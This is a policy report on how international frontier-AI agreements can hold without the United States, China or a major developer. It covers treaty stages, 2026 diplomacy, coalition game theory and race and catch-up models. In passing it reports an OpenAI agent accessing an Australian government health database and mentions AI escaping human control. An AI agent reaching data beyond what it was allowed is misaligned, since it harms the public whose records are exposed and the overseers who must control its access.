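# International frontier-AI agreements without a major state or developer: how they can be designed to hold

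## What an absent state or developer does to an AI agreement

An international agreement on frontier AI is a commitment among states, sometimes joined by companies, about how they will train or oversee the most capable AI models. Proposals range from a ceiling on the size of training runs to a hotline for warnings. Drafters usually assume that every state with a leading AI industry will take part. But the United States and China lead the field, and as of December 2026 neither has accepted an international limit on frontier AI, so an agreement may have to work without one of them or without a large developer. This report calls a state or developer that has accepted the obligations a member, and one that never joined or has left an outsider. The members together form the coalition.

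### Training runs and three kinds of agreement

Developers train a model by running large amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. A frontier training run produces a model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Compute means the chips and processing used for this work, and is measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications.

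There are two ways to count the FLOP in a run. One starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed reached in practice × time

A hundred thousand chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, working at 40 per cent of that peak for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The other starts from the model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words or word fragments in the training data. Each parameter takes part in roughly two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and roughly four when the training procedure corrects it, which add up to the factor of six. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This calculation needs the developer's own records. A foreign government can at least estimate the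 number of chips in a data centre, so the hardware count is more useful when an outsider does not share its records. Drafters also have to decide whether the total includes training after the main run. If it does not, a developer can stay under the threshold by moving some of its training to that later phase.

A compute limit bars members from training above a set number of FLOP. Compute reporting lets members train but requires them to declare any run or site above a reporting threshold, which may be set in FLOP or chips. The European Union's AI Act contains a similar domestic rule, which requires developers to notify the European Commission when the training of a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP. Under a notification agreement, members tell each other about particular events, such as the start of a very large run or a serious accident. The United States and China agreed in September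 2026 on a channel for AI incidents, which was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

The harm from an absent state or developer depends on what the agreement does. If it limits training compute, an outsider that exceeds the limit gains an advantage over everyone who complies. If it requires reporting, an outsider that doesn't report leaves the record incomplete, but the members' declarations about themselves are as good as before. A notification channel needs only two states.

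### Signature, ratification and consent

States join a treaty in stages, under general rules set out in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Signing usually shows that a state approves the text and intends to consider joining. After signing, the state must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose unless it has made clear that it will not join. A state binds itself by ratifying the treaty, though some states use "acceptance" or "approval" instead. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must first consent to a treaty in the constitutional sense. The obligations begin when the treaty enters into force, and its text sets the conditions for that, often a certain number of ratifications.

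The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed and hosts, shows these stages in progress. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that there were 38 founding members by November and that China was the first to approve the agreement. Russia's government accepted it later that month and instructed the foreign ministry to notify China, according to Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). China is the depositary, the government that keeps the official record of who has joined. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), from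 the Russian business site Клерк.ру, gives 26 November as the date of entry into force, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so the date may concern only Russia's acceptance.

Political declarations don't go through these stages. Leaders endorse them on the day they are issued, without a parliamentary vote, and a government that later ignores one breaks no treaty. Most international texts on AI from the past two years are political declarations.

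A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The coalition can withhold goods from an outsider or offer it something to change course, but cannot bind it. The closest alternative is action by the UN Security Council, whose binding decisions apply to every UN member because all members accepted that power in the UN Charter. In September 2026 France convened the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI. It argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring the technology within the Council's remit, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But the United States and China each hold a veto, so the Council cannot impose a limit on either against its will.

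### Forms of absence

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so their nuclear weapons programmes did not breach it. A state can also sign a treaty without ratifying it. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and the treaty has still not entered into force. North Korea, which had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003. A state that withdrew from an AI agreement would keep whatever it had learnt from the other members' declarations.

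Reservations are harder to see from a list of members. A reservation is a joining state's statement that it excludes or changes part of a treaty for itself, where the treaty permits this. When Britain and France joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war, they accepted the ban only towards other members, and only while their enemies kept to it. A state might likewise accept a compute limit but exempt its military data centres. It would count as a member even though its most important runs were outside the agreement.

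A developer can remain outside an agreement even when its state joins, because a treaty binds states and not the companies inside them. The developer has no duty to comply until the state writes its promise into domestic law. It may refuse until then, or go to court afterwards. Companies differ on restraint. According to a column in The Brussels Times (2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the September 2026 call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to "pace the frontier", while the heads of Meta and Nvidia resisted it.

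### How absence does harm

A state or developer outside an agreement can create the danger that the agreement is meant to prevent. On 21 September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, and 21 other leaders backed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", a non-binding appeal for mandatory testing, common standards and possibly a new UN institution. The United States was not on the list, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Two days later, according to the Center on International Cooperation, Albanese disclosed that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) from the American company OpenAI had accessed a government health statistics database. The appeal could not have prevented this, and even a binding version would have given Australia no authority over a developer in a country that had stayed out.

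Lost advantage is the harm that governments raise most often. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a Harvard fellow who once led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that the United States may lose its strategic lead if American developers slow down while China continues at full speed. Wagman adds that if China restrains its own developers but believes that American ones are advancing in secret, it has every reason to defect. A member that has no means of checking may therefore leave because of a lead that does not exist.

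Restricted work, chips or researchers can also move from members to outsiders, which is called leakage. US export rules limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, but those companies can rent computing power in data centres abroad. On 16 November the US Commerce Department took steps to restrict the chips that such centres use, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Under a compute limit, a developer could likewise rent an outsider's data centre for a run that its own government forbids. Researchers might follow the work, but this is conjecture because no international limit yet exists.

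Support for military AI declarations has fallen, but this is weak evidence that rivals' absence alone drives members out. Around 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a modest "blueprint for action" at the earlier summits in The Hague and Seoul. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed a more concrete text, and neither the United States nor China was among them, Asia Financial reported. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by not restraining itself, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. He said Russia and China were moving very fast. But delegates also blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, and an adviser to the process said the more concrete wording made some governments uncomfortable.

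### Where the major states stand in December 2026

The United States and China have not both backed any of the five main texts below, and none of the five caps training.

| Text | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris AI summit statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | Refused |
| Military AI declaration, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | Outside | Founding member | Not among the first 29 signatories |
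| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Not on the first list | Not on the first list | Not on the first list |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Signed | Outside | Signed |

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit statement for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

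The American position has since hardened. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. That month, President Trump rejected the calls to slow down. On 19 November he told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports.

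Yet his administration does make agreements of its own choosing. VOA reports that in the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates, agreed to protect AI supply chains and to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. According to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent added that competition between the two countries would continue as before.

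China advocates universal institutions but declines to slow down. Its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's pacing proposal as fearmongering. The column in The Brussels Times suggests a reason: Chinese models are closing the gap and China is adding electricity supply faster than the United States, so a ceiling now would bind it just as its advantages begin to matter. This is one columnist's interpretation, but it fits what China has done. In Shenzhen, Xi said that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Shortly before, his ambassador in Washington had invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. WAICO's published aims are cooperation, shared technology and the coordination of national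 strategies. They include no restriction on training, so China's support for WAICO doesn't show whether it would accept one.

Other governments do not divide neatly between the United States and China. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia and Brazil among WAICO's first signatories. No G7 or EU state was among them, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*. Kazakhstan helped found WAICO and also endorsed the September call for control. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates endorsed that call and then signed the American-led declaration. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the declaration in late November, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). At the UN General Assembly, Türkiye asked for a convention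 on AI. Pakistan backed the pacing of frontier AI but warned that it "must not become a new form of gatekeeping", as Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) report in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*. A sizeable group of states is willing, but a compute limit opened for signature now would probably begin without the United States or China, whose developers it would chiefly restrain.

### Three views of a partial agreement

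Some hold that a partial agreement is a useful start. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sees little hope at present that the United States and China will accept a binding treaty on the pace of AI. As a realistic first step, he proposes a new international body to set standards for AI, modelled on the boards that govern global finance. His proposal is in a *Foreign Affairs* essay that appeared in Greek as Trager (2026), *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. Members can settle definitions and tests early, so a state that joins later finds working rules. An agreement can also include every state but cover only a few issues. At the Security Council, Amodei proposed narrow agreements that all countries can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance,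 global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Such agreements leave most frontier training unregulated. A broader pact may still regulate little that matters if the leading states stay out. The Brussels Times' columnist makes this complaint about Europe, which has detailed rules for frontier models and no means of getting the United States or China to adopt them.

Amodei has also argued for a coalition of allies. According to a critical paper, *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), his June 2026 essay proposed that democracies coordinate their regulation, share advanced chips among trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access, with universal participation as a longer-term aspiration. The argument depends on control of inputs. If outsiders cannot reach the frontier without the coalition's chips, their refusal to join does the members little harm. Bessent gave this argument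 some support in November when he said China was probably "many years behind" in chips, though he was defending his own government's policy. But if Chinese models are closing the gap, as the Brussels columnist believes, a lag in chips does not guarantee an equal lag in models. Controlling chips also does not protect a coalition from its own developers. The agent in the Australian database came from a company in the United States, which would be the leading member of any such coalition.

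Ryan himself argues that governance has to reach as far as the risks do. A biological weapon designed with AI's help threatens people whatever their government has signed, and so does a system that escapes human control. He adds that inspectors need access to the places where dangerous work happens, including in rival states, and that governments are more likely to obey rules they helped to write. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that individual countries cannot contain these risks. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, reaches a similar conclusion on grounds of fairness. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said at WAICO's launch, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Ryan concedes that the main difficulty is agreeing on verification. Negotiators spent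 a decade on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, and the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. He takes this as a reason to start work on verification early.

The case for near-universal membership is stronger when it concerns capability than when it concerns the number of countries. A compute limit with 190 members but without the United States and China would cover few frontier runs today, whereas those two alone could cover most of them. Waiting for everyone also lets any hesitant government block the rest. But if a single unrestrained run could cause a catastrophe across borders, a limit that omits even one capable state leaves its members exposed, even if they all comply. Supporters of a partial limit therefore need reason to think that the outsider cannot soon carry out such a run, or that the members could still respond if it tried.

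## When states gain by joining and when they gain by staying out

Whether a government gains by joining an AI agreement depends partly on what the other members would do without it. If they would carry on, it can stay out and still enjoy most of the safety they provide while training its own models, but it loses that safety if they would give up. Economists have studied this choice since the early 1990s, mainly for pollution treaties, and their results are discouraging for agreements that require a lot from many states. The economists' models only partly fit AI, because a state that stays out of an AI agreement may undo what the members achieve and may gain a lead over them.

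### Agreements that enforce themselves

No outside authority can enforce a treaty, so the economist Scott Barrett, in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), looked for agreements that would survive on their members' self-interest alone. Such a coalition is stable when no member gains by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider gains by joining (external stability). These conditions go back to a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels, according to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026). Cartels have a similar problem because a firm that stays out can sell at the high price without cutting its own output.

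The models usually run in three stages. States first decide separately whether to join. The members then choose their actions together to maximize their combined benefit. Finally, each outsider does what is best for itself. Because the members choose together, they can also adjust their actions together when a state joins or leaves. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* compares this to a carrot and a stick. The members do more when a state joins, which rewards it, and less when a state leaves, which punishes that state but also hurts the members.

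Barrett concluded that when many states share a problem, such agreements can do little to improve on what the states would do separately. His later book, *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), cites the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as one of a few treaties that succeeded, but he thinks most treaties barely change what states do.

### An example with ten states

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, uses a model simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose that ten equal states each choose whether to restrain their AI developers. Restraint costs a state 3.5. It also gives every state, including the one that restrains itself, a benefit of 1. If n states restrain themselves:

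payoff to a state that restrains itself = n − 3.5

payoff to a state that does not = n

A state that restrained itself alone would lose 3.5 and gain 1, so none does. But if all ten restrained themselves, each would have a net gain of 6.5.

If three members restrained themselves, each would get 3 − 3.5, a loss of 0.5, so a coalition of three does not act. With four members, each gains 0.5. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop restraining themselves and the one that left gets nothing, so all four stay. An outsider gets 4 without restraining itself and would get only 5 − 3.5, or 1.5, by joining, so it stays out. The stable coalition therefore has four members, and the ten states together gain 26, compared with 65 if all of them joined.

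A larger coalition would not last. Suppose all ten states have joined and one considers leaving. The other nine would still gain 5.5 each from restraint, so they would continue, and the leaver would get 9 instead of 6.5. Members could threaten to give up restraint if anyone left, but each of them would lose 5.5 by carrying out the threat, and they could agree to drop it. Barrett therefore counts only punishments that the members would want to carry out, both separately and as a group. Even in his version with endless repetition, full cooperation with these numbers can last among at most four states.

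The number of members is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of restraint divided by the benefit of each act of restraint. Changing the cost shows why the theory predicts small coalitions where cooperation would achieve most:

| Cost of restraint | Members in the stable coalition | Gain to each state if all ten take part |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 8.5 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 |

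A few states find restraint worthwhile by themselves when its drawbacks are small compared with its benefits, and the rest can rely on them. When the drawbacks are nearly as large as the benefits, restraint is worthwhile only if every state takes part, so each state knows that its departure would end the agreement.

A treaty's benefit is what it adds to what states would do alone. Barrett points out that industrial countries had so much to gain from banning ozone-depleting chemicals that each would have done so by itself. The Montreal Protocol's harder tasks were to bring in poorer countries and to stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Likewise, if a government would already stop its developers from releasing a model that helps make biological weapons, it needs no treaty to persuade it. A treaty adds most where governments would not restrain themselves alone, but it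 is also hardest to sustain in those cases.

A penalty on outsiders can keep all ten states in the coalition. A state that leaves the full coalition gains 2.5 (9 minus 6.5), so if outsiders lose at least that much, for example through trade restrictions, no state gains by leaving. Once four states have joined, the penalty also gives the remaining states a reason to join. It does not give the first four a reason to join, because a state that joins too small a group gets no restraint from the others. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find that linking trade to such a problem creates at best a coordination game, in which states must coordinate on the better of several stable outcomes. Members must also be willing to impose the penalty, which may hurt their own trade.

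The figure of four is not a forecast for AI, because Karp and Simon (2012) showed that the prediction of small coalitions depends on the particular formulas that earlier economists chose. Under other assumptions about costs, large coalitions can be stable even where the gains are large. Differences between states can also help. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), which applies the theory to space debris, cites research in which unequal costs and benefits allowed larger and more useful coalitions. Frontier AI is among the most unequal international problems, since two states have most of the leading developers. Even so, a state has reason to stay in an agreement only if its departure would change what the others do or bring a penalty.

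### Free-riding and spoiling

The outsiders in the example are free-riders. They benefit from the members' restraint without restraining themselves, but they leave the members no worse off than before. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same temptation in AI: countries benefit when others restrict dangerous capabilities but would rather keep their own advantages. A spoiler does more harm, because its own activity reduces or destroys what the members achieve. A state that trains a dangerous model while others hold back is both a free-rider and a spoiler. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would restrict frontier development, lists countries outside the agreement among the threats to its success.

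Suppose one of the ten states is powerful and stays out, and its continued work cuts the benefit of each act of restraint from 1 to 0.4. Restraint now needs at least nine members (3.5 ÷ 0.4 = 8.75), so all the other states must join. Each of them then gains only 0.1 (9 × 0.4 − 3.5). If one refuses, the remaining eight would lose 0.3 each, so they would stop restraining themselves too.

This coalition is formally stable because any member that left would end it. But that also gives each of the nine a veto over the whole agreement, and a small rise in the cost of restraint would make it collapse. If the powerful state's work cut the benefit below about 0.39, even nine members would lose. The nine also have a strong reason to bargain with the powerful state. If it joined and the benefit returned to 1, each of them would gain 6.4 more than before and could offer it part of that gain in return.

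How far AI resembles this case depends on how the danger arises. The economist Hal Varian distinguished three kinds of shared protection, which *SoK* (2019), a survey of security models for cryptocurrencies, illustrates with city walls. Protection may depend on the total work of all the builders, on the wall's lowest stretch, or, if the city has several walls, on the highest one. Barrett's basic model is of the first kind, since it adds up everyone's efforts. An AI agreement is closer to the second if one unrestricted run could cause a catastrophe.

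Partial restraint may still reduce the danger. If ten developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the combined risk is about 40 per cent. If nine stop, the risk falls to 5 per cent, all of it from the tenth. The reduction is smaller if leakage makes the tenth developer's models more dangerous. It could also be smaller if most of the original risk came from the tenth developer, as it might if that developer was already the leader.

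Penalties have to do more against a spoiler than against a free-rider, because a spoiler that accepts the penalty and stays out still endangers the members, while a free-rider that does so leaves them as safe as before. The penalty must also outweigh the value of the lead the spoiler expects to gain. In the ten-state example, a lead worth 5 would raise the necessary penalty from 2.5 to 7.5. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that cautious developers have the competitive advantage if breaking the rules leaves a developer worse off than following them. That condition is hard to meet when a government believes the lead would be decisive, because it may accept almost any loss of trade to get it.

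Fear of catastrophe can sometimes make states cooperate without the threat of a penalty. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, considers a danger that begins at a precise threshold known to everyone. If the loss is far greater than the cost of avoiding it, states no longer want to free-ride and need only coordinate, each doing its share because the others will do theirs. In an earlier experiment that he uses as an example, the six players in each group received €40 each and had ten rounds to pay into a common fund, without talking. If the fund reached €120, they kept what they had left. Otherwise, each had a 90 per cent chance of losing it. Five of the ten groups failed to reach the target.

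Barrett argues that a treaty would have solved the players' problem. Each of the six would pay €20 and keep €20. If one withdrew, the other five could cut their total payment to €84, and the player who left would have to pay the missing €36 or face the likely loss of everything. It would pay and keep only €4, so it would not withdraw. This deterrent fails when nobody knows where the danger begins, because each state can tell itself that going a little further will probably do no harm, and free-riding returns. In his model, uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not have this effect. An AI treaty can set a compute limit at an exact number of FLOP, but nobody knows the number at which a model becomes catastrophic, so states cannot rely on fear of crossing that threshold to keep everyone below it.

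### A race between two states

Barrett also argued that a treaty which deters states from leaving will deter them from cheating, because the worst a cheating state can do is behave as if it had left. But he assumed that every state can see what the others are doing, whereas a state that trains a forbidden model in secret gets a head start before anyone reacts.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, modelled the value of that head start. The guarantees are proposed devices on AI chips that could prove what a chip has done or block forbidden uses. Two rival states or blocs either keep to an agreement or defect from it and race. If both keep to it, each gets 1. A state that wins a race without a catastrophe gets W. The loser gets 0, and so do both sides if there is a catastrophe. Once one side detects a defection, it races too. The first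 to defect can therefore expect:

W × (1 − p) × q

Here p is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and q is the first defector's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. The agreement is stable as long as the result is below 1 for both sides.

Aarne and Petrie take a prize of 1.5 and a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe as an example. Defection then pays only if the first defector has about a 74 per cent chance of winning. They base the 10 per cent partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They reason that an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous than the researchers' average case. The prize of 1.5 is a judgement about how much governments want dominance, and they acknowledge that the result is sensitive to it. The formula gives these minimum chances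 of winning before defection pays:

| Value of winning | No risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | One-in-three risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 74% | Never pays |
| 2 | 50% | 56% | 75% |
| 3 | 33% | 37% | 50% |

An agreement is more stable if the first state to defect gains little advantage. Aarne and Petrie compare two designs. In the first, members prove to each other that they are complying but remain able to stop complying. A state that catches its rival cheating can start racing at once, so the defector's chance of winning stays close to 50 per cent. In the second, the chips enforce the rules. A state that secretly found a way around the rules could pull ahead while its rival was still trying to unlock its own chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore think the first design would probably be more stable. But if that agreement collapsed, both sides would have large amounts of unrestricted compute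 ready for a very fast race. The first design would also fail if a few hours of rule-breaking could give one side a decisive advantage, which Aarne and Petrie did not find plausible in 2025.

They apply the same model to the decision to join, where one state may start well ahead. They claim that a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning might still join, given plausible values. With the values in their own example it would not, because staying out would be worth 1.08 (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8) and the agreement would be worth 1. The claim can still hold if the leader is more worried about catastrophe than in the example, putting the risk above about 17 per cent, or if it values winning less, at under about 1.39.

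The weaker state could also offer concessions, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. It expects 0.27 from the race and would get 1 from the agreement, while the leader needs just over 0.08 more to change its mind. This leaves plenty of room for a deal if the weaker state has something the leader wants and the leader trusts it to deliver.

One of the general rules in their appendix contains an error. They write that cooperation is stable, whatever the defector's chance of winning, if the risk of catastrophe is greater than 1/W. By their own formula, the threshold should be 1 − 1/W. The two are equal when W is 2, but when W is 4 the printed rule requires a risk above 25 per cent and the correct one a risk above 75 per cent. Anyone who used the printed rule for a very large prize would think an agreement much more stable than it was.

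The model also treats defeat as no better than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that this is unrealistic, since a state would presumably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If defeat were worth 0.5, the first defector in their example would need a 61 per cent chance of winning instead of 74 per cent. The assumption also makes the threat to race in response convincing, because a state that holds back gets nothing. But a government that fears catastrophe more than defeat might not race. A rival that expected this would have less reason to keep the agreement, just as Barrett's states ignore threats that would hurt those who carry them out.

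### When a government thinks catastrophe unlikely

Each government makes the calculation using its own estimate of the danger. The agreement lasts only if both want to stay, so its survival may depend on the less worried government. Suppose both value winning at 2. A government that sees a one-in-three risk of catastrophe would need a 75 per cent chance of winning before it defected. One that sees no risk would defect if its chance of winning were better than even, as it normally would be for the first to break an agreement. If that government valued winning at 3, it might race even if it thought it would probably lose.

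Penalties are also less effective against states that doubt the danger. In the ten-state example, a state that thought each act of restraint was worth only 0.3 to it would gain 3.2 by leaving the full coalition, so a penalty of 2.5 would not keep it in.

Aarne and Petrie give little attention to low estimates of risk, because governments that see little danger are unlikely to negotiate an agreement. That is reasonable for the founders, but a major state may stay out because it is less worried than they are. Governments do not always say publicly what they believe, but the American and Chinese responses to the September 2026 calls to slow down do not suggest that either government thinks the risk is high enough to make restraint attractive.

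Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also find that the perceived level of risk is decisive. They model two competing firms, but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can speed up or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The risk of disaster begins when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium (an outcome in which neither firm would gain by changing its own plan) is racing. When the risk is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which equally capable firms advance no faster than safety research. At intermediate levels, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

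Their formulas show how much risk it takes for pacing to be the better outcome for both. Two firms that are level with each other and with safety research do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together when:

h ≥ (1 − g) × (a − b)

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing creates risk at a constant rate h, and safety research advances at g, a fraction of the firms' maximum speed. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate a, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate b. Suppose that safety research moves at half the maximum speed and that profits would grow by 4 per cent a year if both firms raced. Pacing together is then better for the two firms jointly once racing carries a risk of about 2 per cent a year, but either firm may still race if it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time,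 which supports Aarne and Petrie's emphasis on quick detection.

A less cautious state outside an agreement may race to overtake a leader that has paused. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leading state and a laggard that each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. In the model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the perceived harm of catastrophe can exceed the value of winning. If both states consider that harm great enough, both pause. If they worry less and are close to level, both race. In a middle case, both would prefer a joint pause but neither trusts the other to keep to it. In the fourth outcome, the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard races, because it sees a chance to overtake and is not worried enough to stop. A coalition of cautious states faces this fourth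 outcome if a less cautious rival is not far behind.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a joint pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as a serious danger. Much of their evidence is open letters and polls, including a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. These show what experts and the public think, which may influence governments but is a poor measure of what governments believe. Two of the authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its authors accept that the conditions for a pause currently look limited.

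Greater alarm might not be enough in any case. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of a shared catastrophe does not deter players from racing for a prize that only the winner gets. The harm would fall equally on every player, so it cancels out when a player compares moving first with waiting. Even a small chance of controlling the technology by moving first is better than the second mover's chance of zero.

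This contradicts the other race models, in which a more harmful or more likely catastrophe does encourage restraint. The results differ because the models differ on whether one state's restraint makes catastrophe less likely. If a rival will soon build the dangerous system anyway, a state that holds back gives up control without preventing the harm. If the rival would also hold back, or could not build the system for years, restraint does reduce the danger, and a worse catastrophe gives the state more reason to hold back. For a coalition with a determined outsider, whether restraint reduces the danger depends largely on how long the outsider needs to catch up.

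## How long members can hold back while an outsider advances

Members with a six-month lead may be able to hold back for longer than six months, because an outsider that has been learning from them slows down as it catches up and has less left to learn. Catch-up time is how long an advancing rival needs to reach the level where the leader stopped. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates this time for two countries and then considers how long an agreement between them to pause could last. The single-author working paper uses illustrative inputs. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and states that he checked all of it.

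### Why a six-month lead can give twelve months

In Gan's model the follower advances in two ways. Its own research moves it forward at a speed a. It also benefits from diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, which closes a share d of the capability gap G each month:

follower's speed = a + d × G

As the gap narrows, the follower gains less from diffusion and has to rely more on its own research. If the leader halts and a stays constant:

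catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ d, where u = d × G ÷ a

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and u is the follower's progress from diffusion relative to its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt.

Suppose the gap is 100 points, and the follower gains 3.4 points a month from its own research and 13.3 from diffusion. At that combined speed of 16.7 points a month it would close the gap in six months, which is what a six-month lead means. But its speed falls as it approaches the leader:

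| Months after the leader halts | Gap remaining | Follower's speed (points a month) | Share of progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 16.7 | 80% |
| 3 | 59 | 11.2 | 70% |
| 6 | 31 | 7.5 | 55% |
| 9 | 12 | 5.0 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0% |

Gan took the twelve months and the lead from *How to pace the US frontier*, which the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project published in August 2026. He did not derive the twelve months from data. The group puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Gan then worked out how much diffusion would make these two estimates consistent.

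The share of a follower's progress that comes from diffusion depends heavily on the size of the leader's lead. With a catch-up time of twelve months, the share is 94 per cent for a four-month lead, 80 per cent for six months and 58 per cent for eight. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up as models improve and chips accumulate, it is 81 per cent for a six-month lead. Nobody has measured the real share. A follower six months behind that had kept pace entirely through its own research would catch a halted leader in six months, so members that overestimated diffusion would also overestimate how long they can hold back.

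### When a slower leader is overtaken

A leader can slow down without halting. If it advances at a steady speed v, the gap moves towards a new level:

gap in the long run = (v − a) ÷ d

In the example above, if the leader halved its speed to 8.3 points a month, its lead would shrink from 100 points to about 37 and then stay there. But if the leader later had to halt, the follower would catch up in about seven months instead of twelve.

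The leader loses its lead if it advances more slowly than the follower can through its own research, which here is 3.4 points a month. At two points a month, the leader would fall behind after about 18 months, unless it had already finished its programme.

In Gan's full model, the leader normally spends half its compute on capability research, but it can stay ahead indefinitely with as little as 0.86 per cent. The minimum is this low because the follower's own research runs at only about 13 per cent of the leader's normal speed when the two are equally capable. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the leader needs a share of 0.5 × 0.131², or about 0.0086. The minimum would be higher against a stronger rival, and a leader that stayed close to it would have almost no time to respond if the follower sped up.

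### What one-sided restraint buys

Gan's risk figures cover what he calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, and the leader's programme alone carries a 75 per cent chance of a catastrophic failure or loss of control. These numbers also come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example".

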